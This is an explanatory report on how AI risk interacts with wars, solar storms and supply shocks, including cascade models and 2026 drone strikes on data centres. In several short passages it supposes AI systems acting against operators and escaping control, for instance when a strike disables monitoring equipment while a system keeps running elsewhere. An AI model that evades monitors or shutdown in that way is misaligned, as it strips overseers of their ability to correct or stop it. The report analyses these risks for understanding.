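# How AI Risk Interacts with Wars, Solar Storms, Climate Shocks and Other Catastrophes

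## What it means for AI risk and other catastrophes to interact

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes serious harm because people use it as a weapon, it breaks down, or people lose control of it. Researchers who study the largest dangers to humanity usually list it with nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and giant volcanic eruptions, and they usually assess each danger separately. But the dangers can affect each other. A war might change how carefully a government tests an AI system before using it, and AI might change how likely a war is. It is much clearer that such effects exist than how large they are or whether they raise or lower the total risk.

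A global catastrophe is an event that causes enormous loss of life or well-being worldwide. A common threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity. Most wars, storms and epidemics fall far short of that, but they still matter here because even a modest shock may change how people build, secure and use AI.

A chain of this sort began in March 2026, during Iran's war with Israel and the United States, when missiles hit Ras Laffan, the hub where Qatar processes its natural gas. The damage cut the plant's helium output, according to the company statement in Arab News' *QatarEnergy says it needs to declare force majeure on some LNG contracts*. Helium is mostly a by-product of gas processing, as St. John (2026) explains in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*. Chipmakers use it to draw heat away during manufacture, and AI companies need huge numbers of chips to train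 and run their models. A missile strike in the Gulf could therefore, in principle, disrupt the chip supply of an AI laboratory in California. However, a chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any chip plant shutting down. If chips did run short, AI might become less reliable for the people who depend on it, or dangerous systems might arrive later.

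### Three kinds of AI risk

Which of those effects matters more depends on the type of AI failure. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. AI misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm, such as to commit fraud or help make a biological weapon. In an AI service failure, a system that people depend on stops working or gives wrong outputs, which can happen without anyone intending harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, groups loss of control and unreliable outputs under "malfunctions". This section separates them because a shock affects them through different mechanisms.

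A long power cut, for example, causes service failures almost at once in every hospital or bank whose software runs in the affected data centres. It does little to help an AI system escape control and may well hinder an escape, since the system needs electricity too. Its effect on misuse depends on where the attackers' models run. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it on private machines where the developer cannot monitor or withdraw it. An outage at a large AI company could therefore hurt defenders more than attackers.

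A war may leave data centres untouched and still give states and armed groups new reasons to misuse AI. It also gives developers a reason to hurry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that the ordinary pace of development can already create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management, and a war would probably add to that pressure. Such haste would mostly increase the risk of loss of control, because preventing it depends on slow and careful testing.

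The evidence on the three is also uneven. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which uses OECD incident records up to August 2026, ranks misuse, damage to the information people rely on and trouble in critical systems among the risks that already show up most clearly in practice. On loss of control, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged from research published before December 2025 that the systems of that time lacked the necessary capabilities, though they were getting better at working autonomously. That judgement is now a year old. Researchers can study how a shock affects AI services by looking at past outages, but to study how it affects loss of control they have to reason about incentives and oversight. This gap matters because loss of control features so heavily in the worst scenarios that a small change in its probability could outweigh a large change in the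 number of outages.

### Hazard, vulnerability, amplification and latent risk

Early work on global catastrophes tended to equate a risk with the event that starts it, so "asteroid risk" meant the chance of an asteroid strike. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt and colleagues (2025) divide risk into four components.

A hazard is an event or process that can start the harm. Hazards can come from outside human affairs, as asteroids do, or from inside, as nuclear weapons do. An AI system acting against its operators' wishes and a missile strike on a gas plant are both hazards.

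Vulnerability is the property of a system that determines how much harm a given hazard does to it. In the AI chip supply chain, for example, Taiwan's chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*. That dependence determined how much the war could disrupt the factories, without making the war itself more likely.

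Amplification happens when a society's own connections and reactions make the harm from a hazard larger than its direct effect. When the container ship Ever Given ran aground in the Suez Canal in March 2021, the direct damage was slight, but the lost trade income ran to billions of dollars. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes how AI can amplify a shock in financial markets. If many institutions use models with similar training data or designs, the models can react alike under stress. The institutions then buy or sell together, and the market swings further than it otherwise would. The models' similarity is a vulnerability that exists even when markets are calm, but amplification begins only once something has gone wrong.

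Latent risk is a risk that people create now but that becomes active only in some later state of the world. The standard example is cooling the planet with reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. If a war or a collapse stopped the spraying, the suppressed warming would return very quickly. With AI, the obvious candidate is lost skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. An organisation whose staff can no longer do their work unaided suffers little while the AI service runs, but might suffer greatly in a month without it. That later harm is so far an inference, since the evidence covers only the weakening of skill.

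Arnscheidt and colleagues also borrow an analogy that explains why such weaknesses are easy to miss. If a hundred ladders leaning against a wall are tied together, each is much less likely to fall, but if one does fall, they all fall. Connections between countries, companies and machines work similarly. They let resources flow to wherever there is a small shortfall, but they let failures spread when the shortfall is large. A run of years with few small accidents is therefore weak evidence that a big one is unlikely.

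An acknowledged weakness of the framework is that it still treats a hazard as an event that strikes with some probability. This fits poorly when hazards trigger one another or unfold slowly. AI and a war may behave this way, so it helps to have names for the ways failures combine.

### Cascades, compound shocks and common causes

In a cascading failure, one part of a system fails and causes other parts to fail in turn. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake caused a tsunami that flooded the nuclear plant's backup power, and the reactors overheated without it.

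A compound shock is two or more hazards that strike together or in close succession and do more harm than they would separately. For example, Australia's 2019–2020 fires burned while parts of the country were already in drought and a heatwave, according to PreventionWeb, the website of the UN's disaster-reduction office.

A common-cause failure occurs when one event makes several supposedly independent parts or safeguards fail. For example, an automatic monitor might watch an AI system while an engineer stands by to shut it down, but if both depend on the same network, a storm that cuts it would make both safeguards fail.

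Engineers already use similar distinctions. *Compound and Cascading Hazards*, from the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, sorts the external events that threaten nuclear plants by whether one event triggers another, a common cause produces several effects at once, or unrelated events happen to overlap.

The distinction matters when calculating risk. If an AI system has two safeguards that each fail on one day in a hundred, and they fail independently, both are down on one day in 10,000. If there is also a one in a thousand chance each day of an event that disables both, the chance that both are down rises to about 11 in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from that rare event. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever safeguards are good and share a weakness. Improving either safeguard further would barely reduce the risk, while removing the shared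 weakness would reduce it substantially.

Many organisations use the same few AI models. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that when essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure, failures that would otherwise have stayed isolated may become correlated. For example, a hospital, its insurer and its supplier might each keep a sensible backup, but if all the backups run on one company's model, they could fail at the same time.

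Studying the parts of a compound shock separately can miss the danger altogether. *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (2026) examines supply networks among firms and finds that some firms that look unimportant individually become important to the whole network when they fail together. Ranking firms by the damage each would do by failing alone misses these combinations, which matter because wars, natural disasters and trade restrictions cause many firms to fail at once.

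### Five effects to look for

AI can affect or be affected by another shock, for better or worse. Five effects cover most of the possibilities.

1. The shock makes an AI failure likelier. A government at war may deploy a system that it would have tested for another year in peacetime, or a damaged network may feed a model false data.

2. The shock makes an AI failure more harmful. The same wrong output does more damage in a full hospital than in a half-empty one. PreventionWeb draws a similar lesson from floods in Pakistan that affected more than 33 million people: compound hazards wear down people's ability to cope, so that a later hazard does far more harm.

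3. The shock lowers AI risk. Data centres without power train nothing, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* names energy among the bottlenecks that could slow AI progress before 2030. Delay reduces risk only if people use the time to make the systems safer, or if it keeps dangerous systems out of the world for good.

4. AI makes the shock likelier or worse. *Dark Speculation* (2025) gives four examples of AI catastrophe, and all of them run through something else: transport, the power grid, a new pathogen or military escalation. AI need not even malfunction for this. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AI development, the worry being that a state might attack a rival before the rival's AI gives it a decisive lead.

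5. AI makes the shock less likely or easier to handle. The same tools that help an intruder find weaknesses in a power company's software help the company to repair them. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

A single event can produce several of these effects at once, some raising AI risk and others lowering it. A war may leave AI developers short of chips but also scare them into cutting corners on safety, and the net effect is hard to judge by reasoning alone. The effects can also form a loop. If AI raises the chance of a war and the war then weakens oversight of AI, each problem worsens the other, and studying either one separately would miss this.

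The opposite error is to treat a plausible chain as probable. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step from a first failure to a lasting catastrophe needs its own argument, because evidence for one step does not necessarily support the others. There is good evidence for the first steps in the helium chain, but very little so far for the last.

### Why the two subjects grew apart

Two largely separate research traditions are relevant to these interactions. One studies systemic risk, meaning the way small disruptions spread through connected systems until something large fails. (The EU's AI Act uses the term differently, applying it to AI models that could cause large-scale harm.) The other studies worst cases, especially human extinction. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, researchers typically study AI, biotechnology, climate change and nuclear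 war separately, while work on systemic risk rarely deals with the worst outcomes.

AI risk research mostly follows the worst-case tradition. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,437 documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk and grouped them by shared references. AI received the most attention, with climate change a close second, and most papers in the AI group focused on extinction. Even studies that consider several AI dangers tend to treat them one at a time. For example, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps a causal pathway for each type of risk.

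One exception is Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which considers harms that accumulate until society can no longer absorb them. Jehn and colleagues also mention a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, which argues that present-day AI could worsen the dangers of pandemics, climate change and nuclear war by raising political tension and weakening cybersecurity. But the gaps are large. The literature on nuclear war did not form its own group in the survey, and Jehn and colleagues found no document that looked explicitly at great-power conflict as a global catastrophic risk.

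## How failures spread between systems that depend on each other

Researchers who study systemic risk have described in some detail how failures spread from one system to another, mostly in power grids, communications and finance. Their work also applies to AI, because AI models run in data centres, which need electricity, cooling, network connections and a supply of chips.

### Four kinds of dependence

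Engineers still classify dependence between systems as physical, cyber, geographic or logical, following Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly's 2001 paper *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*. A single pair of systems can have more than one of these types of dependence.

Physical dependence means that one infrastructure needs a material output of another. A railway, for example, can deliver coal to a power station that supplies the railway's electricity. A data centre needs electricity from the grid and often water for cooling. The water company needs electricity for its pumps, so a blackout can cut off both the data centre's power and its water, and an on-site generator replaces only the power. Dependence on chip supply is also physical but acts more slowly. A data centre that receives no new chips can keep running the ones it has, so a shortage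 mainly limits expansion and repairs.

Cyber dependence means that one infrastructure needs information that another transmits. A data centre with plenty of power and water is useless to its customers if its telecoms links fail. The grid that powers the data centre can also depend on it, for instance if the grid operator runs its demand-forecasting software there.

Geographic dependence arises when parts of several systems sit so close together that one local event can damage them all. Rinaldi and colleagues give the example of a power line and a fibre-optic cable hung under the same bridge. Neither needs the other to work, but an explosion on the bridge could cut both. A second network cable gives a data centre little extra protection if it lies in the same trench as the first.

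Logical dependence covers every other mechanism, and it usually works through human decisions. When petrol is cheap, more holidaymakers drive and the roads become congested, even though the roads are undamaged. An export ban can cut off a data centre's supply of chips without damaging a factory, and a rise in electricity prices can lead a company to train its next model in another country.

Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, observe that assessments rarely include logical dependencies, a category that has become a catch-all for "human factors". This omission is serious for AI risk because most of the ways a war or a pandemic could make loss of control over AI more likely depend on people's decisions. For example, a war puts pressure on governments to deploy AI early.

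### A model of sudden collapse

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) greatly advanced the mathematics of dependence in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, published in *Nature* in 2010. They consider two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station needs one particular computer for control, and that computer needs the same station for power. Within each network, the links between nodes are random.

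A node keeps working only if its partner in the other network works and it belongs to the main cluster of its own network, the one large group of nodes still connected to each other. A power station cut off from the main cluster counts as failed even if it is undamaged.

The cascade starts when a random share of the stations fails, which disables their partner computers. This leaves some of the surviving stations outside the main cluster, so they and their computers fail too. Those losses break up the computer network, and the computers that are cut off fail and disable more stations. The failures go back and forth until no more nodes fail or nothing is left.

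Suppose that nodes have an average of four links within their own network, and that 45% of the nodes fail at the start. Removing the stranded nodes reduces the working share from 55% to 46%. In a single network the failures would stop there, but in the coupled pair the working share keeps falling, to 35%, 28%, 21%, 11% and then zero.

The equations for the final state reduce to a short form. Let *p* be the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, *k* the average number of links and *S* the share still working at the end. For one random network,

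*S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*)).

A node has on average *kS* links to working nodes, and the chance that it has none at all is e^(−*kS*). The equation therefore says that a working node must have survived the initial failure and must have at least one link to the working cluster. In the coupled pair, the node's partner needs such a link in its own network as well, so the bracket is squared:

*S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*))².

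The collapse is sudden because the bracket is squared. When *S* is small, the bracket is roughly *kS*. A single network can then keep a very small cluster going as long as *pk* is greater than 1, so its working share shrinks smoothly to zero as *p* falls to 1/*k*. In the coupled pair, the right-hand side becomes roughly *pk*²*S*², which is much less than *S*, so a small cluster cannot sustain itself. When *p* falls to about 2.46/*k*, the pair's working share drops from about 1.26/*k* straight to zero.

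If nodes have four links on average, a single network fails when the surviving share of its nodes drops below 1/4, or 25%, which means losing three quarters of them. For two interdependent networks the threshold is 2.46/4, or about 61%, so losing about 39% is enough to cause failure.

| Share of nodes removed at the start | Still working at the end, one network | Still working at the end, coupled pair |
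|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

After a loss of 20%, the coupled pair does only slightly worse than the single network, but close to the threshold, one more percentage point of damage takes the pair from 37% to zero. Someone who judged the coupling only by accidents of the smaller size would therefore underestimate its danger.

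Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, the few nodes with very many links, make coupled networks more vulnerable to random failures, although they make a single network more robust. A hub in one network may depend on a node in the other that has only one or two links, and it fails when that node does. For example, a data centre that serves thousands of companies is a hub, but without its own generators it fails when the substation that feeds it does.

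Later work changed some of the assumptions in Buldyrev's model, in which every node needs a partner. According to *Interdependent networks* (2010), if few enough nodes need one, the collapse is gradual instead of sudden. This may not hold for networks constrained by geography. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) replaces the random links with regular grids, in which nodes connect only to their neighbours. In this model, any amount of dependence between the grids makes the collapse sudden. With full dependence, removing about 17% of the nodes destroys both grids, compared with about 41% for a single grid.

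### When connections make systems safer

All of these models leave out the reasons people connect systems, one of which is to share load. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) uses a "sandpile" model, in which grains of load fall on random nodes. A node with more than it can hold passes its load to its neighbours, which may overflow in turn. A second network helps because it can absorb some of the excess.

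In simulations of two linked networks, the share of nodes with a link to the other network was raised from 0.05% to 7.5%. The chance of a cascade sweeping through more than half of a network fell by 70%. Adding many more links raised that chance again, partly because overloads could spread in from the neighbouring network. The extra links also increased the total load the system could hold, which fed larger cascades across both networks. So two grid owners might each make their own grid safer by connecting and still increase the risk of a blackout that covers both.

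Brummitt and colleagues also ran the model on the layouts of two real grids in the south-eastern United States, but electricity does not move like the sand in that model. When a power line fails, its current shifts to other paths, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) approximated this behaviour in a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid, which they coupled to a communication network. After each simulated minute, a control centre collected measurements from every part of the grid it could reach, then cut supply or demand where this would relieve overloaded lines.

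In simulations of a power grid coupled to a communication network, Korkali and colleagues removed 5% of the nodes at random, varied the amount of coupling and compared three designs. In the first, batteries kept the communication equipment working through a blackout, and more coupling made the grid more robust. The same was true of the second, in which a communication node could fail when its area lost power. Coupling did harm only in the third design, where the loss of a communication node immediately shut down the generators and customers at the matching point on the grid. When they applied rules like Buldyrev's to the same grid, it was most robust with no coupling.

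The result therefore depends on what happens to a power station when it loses its control link. If the station keeps running, operators lose some ability to stop a cascade, but they are no worse off than if the link had never existed. If the station shuts down, each link gives failures another way to spread. Korkali and colleagues consider an immediate shutdown unrealistic because real control systems normally have backup batteries. The journal version, *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017), objects that the earlier models ignore functions that coupling makes possible, such as intelligent control during a cascade.

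The simulations are a good reason not to apply Buldyrev's thresholds to real grids, but a weaker reason to think that real grids are safe, because in none of the three designs does the control centre send a wrong command, which is one of the main ways an AI controller could fail. The assumption that decided the results is still a useful test for real grids. A grid operator who adds an AI tool to relieve overloads probably lowers the risk of a blackout if staff can still run the grid without it. If the operator no longer has staff able to do the job by hand, the grid is closer to the design in which coupling did harm.

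### Crises that spread through whole societies

No one has mapped in detail how crises spread through food, finance and politics, so researchers rely on looser frameworks. In *Synchronous failure*, Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015) argue that global crises increasingly arise when several systems break down together for connected reasons. Stresses build up slowly in each system and may multiply each other's effects. When they exceed what the system can cope with, it changes abruptly, and the damage spreads to the systems connected to it. Homer-Dixon and colleagues expect more such crises as the world economy puts more strain on natural resources and as societies become more connected and more alike in their technologies and institutions.

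Homer-Dixon and colleagues' main example is the 2008 financial crisis. Years of cheap credit had inflated American house prices and increased world demand for oil, and the price of oil rose from $90 a barrel in January to nearly $150 in June. They suggest that expensive petrol then made homes in distant suburbs unaffordable for commuters. Defaults soared, and securities backed by those mortgages lost their value. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September, banks stopped doing business with each other, trade shrank and oil fell below $50. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about what triggered the crisis.

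The account is plausible, but it explains a crisis that had already happened. Homer-Dixon and colleagues do not compare that crisis with cases where similar stresses built up without causing a collapse, so their account cannot show how often overload ends in one. They hope studying more crises will reveal early-warning signs, but they do not yet offer any that work.

They also consider the objection that crises make people adapt. For example, world food prices nearly doubled between 2006 and mid-2008, and the major wheat and maize exporters raised production by 25% to 30% the following year. They reply that humanity is in a race between its growing problems and its ability to solve them, and that no one can be sure of the outcome. That is a reasonable answer, but it means the framework does not predict whether people will adapt fast enough.

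*Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) describes a crisis as the result of a stress, which builds over years or decades, and a trigger, an event that takes days or months. Together they push a system out of its stable state, like a ball pushed out of a basin. Stress makes the basin shallower, so a smaller trigger is enough. A polycrisis occurs when crises in several global systems become causally entangled and significantly damage humanity's prospects. The systems may share a stress, one crisis may set off another, or two crises may keep worsening each other. Occasionally one crisis dampens another, as when a communications outage slows panic selling in a stock market crash.

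In the helium shortage of 2026, Taiwan's growing reliance on Qatari gas was a stress, and the missile strike on Ras Laffan was a trigger. Before the war, an analyst using this model could have identified the reliance as a weak point, but could not have predicted when the missiles would come or whether chipmakers would find enough helium elsewhere. Lawrence and colleagues say that stresses are somewhat predictable and that triggers usually are not.

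Both frameworks count an event as a crisis only if it harms many people. By this definition, the Cuban Missile Crisis was only an acute risk of a crisis. The rule makes crises easier to identify and count, but it excludes near misses. For the worst AI outcomes, near misses may be the only evidence available in time to be useful.

### Why the theory gives no probability

Estimating the probability of a large cascade involving AI requires knowing how often sufficiently large shocks occur and how close the affected systems are to their thresholds. Buldyrev and colleagues take the initial damage as given, and none of these studies measures the thresholds of systems that rely on AI. A rough guess would help little, because near a threshold a small error in the estimated damage can completely change the predicted outcome. The network models also mostly assume that failures strike at random, whereas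 a storm hits one region and an attacker chooses targets.

These models also treat each node as either working or failed. That describes an AI service failure fairly well but is a poor fit for misuse or loss of control, because in those cases the problem is that the AI system keeps working.

According to the theory, a large cascade is more plausible if systems stop as soon as a supplier does, if their backups share a location or a model, and if they are already close to capacity. The operators of a data centre or power grid can check whether it meets these conditions. Estimating how often a shock then turns into a cascade requires records of actual wars, storms and outages.

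## Data centres attacked in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia in 2026

In 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked data centres. The strikes stopped AI services along with payments, maps and taxis, and permanently destroyed some customers' data. They are among the few real examples of a war making AI systems fail, and of several backup sites going down in the same week.

### The attacks

In March, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS rents computing and storage to other companies. The drones damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

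AWS divides each of its regions into "availability zones", separate sites meant to keep working if one of them fails. On 15 September, six months after the strikes, AWS said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of its three UAE zones, according to Haranas (2026), *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. The damage in Bahrain had effectively taken the whole region offline. Customers permanently lost the data they had stored in any Bahrain zone, and AWS was still trying to recover data from the other two UAE zones, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. AWS said most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

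By late September Russia was repeatedly striking data centres in Ukraine. Those attacks disrupted internet access and television broadcasts, according to ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026). Ukraine had stored critical data on servers in allied European countries, which helped limit the damage.

Ukraine retaliated in October, mainly against Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, which runs search, maps, taxi, food delivery, payment and cloud services. Drones hit three of the company's six data centres in four days.

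| Date in October | Data centre | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Completely shut down |
| 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules knocked out |
| 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | Completely shut down |
| 14 | Sberbank (Russia's biggest bank), Balakovo | Hit while under construction |
| 18 | VKontakte (a social network), St Petersburg | Hit, with few details from the company |

The campaign may have continued after that, since *Восстановление после атак* (Ветохин, 2026) mentions attacks on Russian data centres in October and November.

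The sites hit in October held roughly 11% of Russia's data centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Banks, shops and news sites also kept their data with Yandex, so the disruption was wider than that figure suggests. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) describes people who could not buy food because all their money was in Yandex's payment service. People with diabetes had trouble with their blood glucose monitoring services. Customers in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis, and some Russian courts reportedly postponed hearings.

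Yandex restored its services much faster than it could replace its equipment. Search, maps, taxis and the voice assistant Alice began to return on 11 October, the day of the third strike, according to Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026). By 29 October the key functions of every service were working again, the newspaper Ведомости reported in *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). Replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive, according to an industry source cited in The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

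On 10 November Yandex said it had recovered 97.16% of its cloud customers' data and that the remaining 2.84% was gone. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates that the loss could be about 100,000 terabytes. The latest figure, from 2 December, is that users of Yandex's file-storage service can again open 99.99% of their files, according to Ведомости's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

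### Why redundancy failed

Data centres are easy targets. A typical one covers about 100,000 square feet, usually above ground, and cannot move. Servers, power equipment and cooling sit close together, so a drone with a fairly small explosive charge can do lasting damage. Russia is also too large for its air defences to cover, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group told ABC News.

Yandex had prepared for the loss of a data centre by running regular drills in which it shut down one of its six and moved the work to the other five.

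Suppose that each of the six sites has a 1% chance of being down on any given day, and that the sites fail independently. On 99.85% of days, at most one site is down. The chance that three particular sites are down together is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. There are 20 ways to choose three sites out of six, so the chance that any three are down is about 20 in a million, or about one day in 140 years. The 1% is an invented figure, but a lower one would make the calculated chance of a triple failure even smaller.

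This calculation assumes that sites fail independently, which is not true when a single attacker targets several of them. A transformer burning out in Sasovo does not change the risk in Kaluga, but if Ukraine bombs the Sasovo data centre because Yandex runs it, the Kaluga and Vladimir sites are in danger for the same reason. Even a one in 1,000 chance on any given day that an attacker has three sites out of action would make the total chance of losing three about 50 times higher than the calculation gives.

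Surviving the loss of more sites also requires much more spare capacity. If six equal sites share the work evenly and one fails, each of the other five has to do 20% more, which they can do if they normally run at no more than about 83% of capacity. If three fail, the survivors have to do twice their usual work, so every site must normally run at no more than 50% of capacity, which is expensive. Yandex lost somewhat less than three full sites, since part of Kaluga survived, but its cloud platform still switched to emergency mode after the third strike. The analyst Eldar Murtazin took this to mean that the company had run out of spare capacity.

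Copies of data survived much better than the services that used them. Yandex says that customers who used its backup tools lost no data, and AWS customers with copies outside the damaged zones could start again elsewhere. But an app also needs a working server to run on. Someone whose glucose monitor depends on a failed server needs another one within hours, even if their past readings are backed up.

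The location of spare sites matters as much as their number. Bahrain's availability zones were separate, but Iranian drones could reach several of them. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* points to the limits of zones as a safeguard when an attack destroys several sites in one region. Ukraine's copies in allied countries were much harder for Russia to attack. Russian policy, by contrast, requires companies to store data inside the country, which keeps the copies within range of Ukrainian drones. The policy creates a logical dependence between the sites, even if no cable connects them.

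Switching to another company may not help either. Yandex advised its cloud customers to arrange backup capacity with three competitors, including VK Cloud, which belongs to the same group as VKontakte. Within about a week, drones hit a data centre serving VKontakte. It is unclear whether VK Cloud used that site, but its customers faced the same attacker. Yandex customers may also have to bear such losses themselves, because on 11 October the company changed its user agreement to class drone and missile attacks as force majeure, so it accepts no liability for the consequences.

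### How companies and governments have responded

The strikes have made the Gulf less attractive for building data centres. The planned Stargate UAE campus, a ten-square-mile site for AI data centres, is reportedly under review after Iran's attacks and an explicit threat against it. The UAE is also considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Insuring data centres in the region now costs more. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if fighting resumed. Connor Martin argues in the Council on Foreign Relations analysis that customers may reasonably ask for assurances against another attack, which none of the big cloud companies in the region can give.

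In Russia, a decree signed by President Putin requires owners of private data centres to reserve 10% of their capacity to help keep the country's computer systems running, as Stan (2026) reports in *Ordinul dat de Putin după ce dronele ucrainene au început să lovească*. If October's strikes had disabled the full 11% of national capacity, a tenth of the remaining 89% would have replaced about 9 of the 11 percentage points lost. The reserve could therefore replace most of the capacity lost in one such campaign, if almost every operator complied and the spare servers could run the lost services. It would probably also leave less computing power for AI.

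Yandex is moving its cloud platform to new, independent sites in the Russian regions and has switched on backups by default, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* reports that Yandex is keeping the new locations secret. Smaller and more scattered sites should reduce the damage from any one strike, but the secrecy may not last, because large data centres are hard to hide. Dispersal suits websites and payments better than the largest AI training runs, which work best with many chips in one place.

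The debate has reached countries that are not at war. In Euronews' *Data centres are the new front line* (2026), a UN adviser argues that Europe should rethink where it builds its AI infrastructure.

### What the strikes did to AI

Most of the harm in October came from the loss of ordinary cloud services, such as payment accounts and taxi apps, and would have happened even without AI chatbots. But Alice and other AI chatbots also failed, which is a clear example of a war disrupting AI services, and ABC News describes lasting disruption to them. These failures did little harm by themselves because people mostly used the chatbots for convenience. The same strike would be much more dangerous in a country where hospitals or banks could not work without AI.

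The strikes may also have made the AI failures harder to cope with, because people who lost Alice could not turn to Yandex's maps, email or search, which were also down. The available reports do not measure how much difference this made.

The effect on AI development is harder to judge. Martin expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race because Russia is far behind the leaders. He cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that the country is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. The headline of Stan's article puts the gap at nine months. On either estimate, the companies building the most capable systems are outside Russia, and Ukraine's drones did not hit them.

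Martin also expected the strikes to set back Russia's own AI efforts. Yandex's three supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips, an American design that Russia cannot easily replace. ServerNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников и заработают на других площадках* (2026) places two of the supercomputers in Sasovo and the third in Vladimir. Of the data centres that the drones hit, those were the two that shut down completely, so it was reasonable to suspect that the chips were lost.

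Ten days after Martin's article, however, Yandex said that the supercomputers were undamaged and that it was installing them at new sites, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). The company has an interest in playing down its losses, but its statement is more direct evidence than an inference from the machines' location, and it weakens the claim that the strikes deprived Russia of its best AI chips. The episode also matters for proposals to sabotage rival AI projects, since an attack can apparently close a building without destroying the computers inside.

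The strikes probably delayed AI development in Russia. Yandex cannot train models on its supercomputers while it is moving them, and Sberbank's unfinished data centre was meant to be an AI hub. Companies in the industry expect a shortage of computing capacity to raise the price of servers and cloud services, and Russian AI developers were already short of chips and electricity. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads the Internet Protection Society, a Russian activist group, said the strikes set the country "far behind in the AI race", but he said this before Yandex announced that its supercomputers had survived. It is too early to tell how long the delay will be.

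A delay in Russia does little to reduce the risk of loss of control, because that risk comes mainly from the most advanced systems. The review of the UAE campus could matter more, since a site of that size might train or run them. But if the developers build the same capacity in another country, the review will mainly change where the risk arises.

The strikes may have briefly reduced misuse. Some cybersecurity experts said traffic from Russian bots fell to 49% of its usual level, and Ukraine's President Zelensky said there was less hatred on social media as a result. Others soon disputed the claim. Even if it was true, the bots' operators could rent servers elsewhere, so the drop would probably not last.

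There is little sign that AI caused the attacks. Kyiv called its strikes on Yandex a response to Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Kyiv's strikes also fitted a wider campaign against infrastructure that large Russian businesses need (Benson, 2026, *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*). These reports also do not describe AI helping to defend or restore the sites.

There is no evidence that the strikes led to a loss of control over an AI system. When a data centre shuts down, any AI system that runs only there stops. The danger would be greater if a strike destroyed the equipment that monitors an AI system while the system kept running at another site, or if engineers skipped security checks in a rush to move it. Both are possible in principle, but there is no evidence that either happened in these attacks.

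## Chip supply shocks and whether slower AI means less risk

The strikes on data centres hit computers that companies were already using. A war can also slow AI by cutting the supply of new chips. In spring 2026, several analysts expected the Iran war to do this by causing a helium shortage. Helium did run short, but the chip industry kept growing. A war over Taiwan could cut chip supply much more. Whether that would make AI safer depends largely on how people would use the extra time.

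### The helium shortage, link by link

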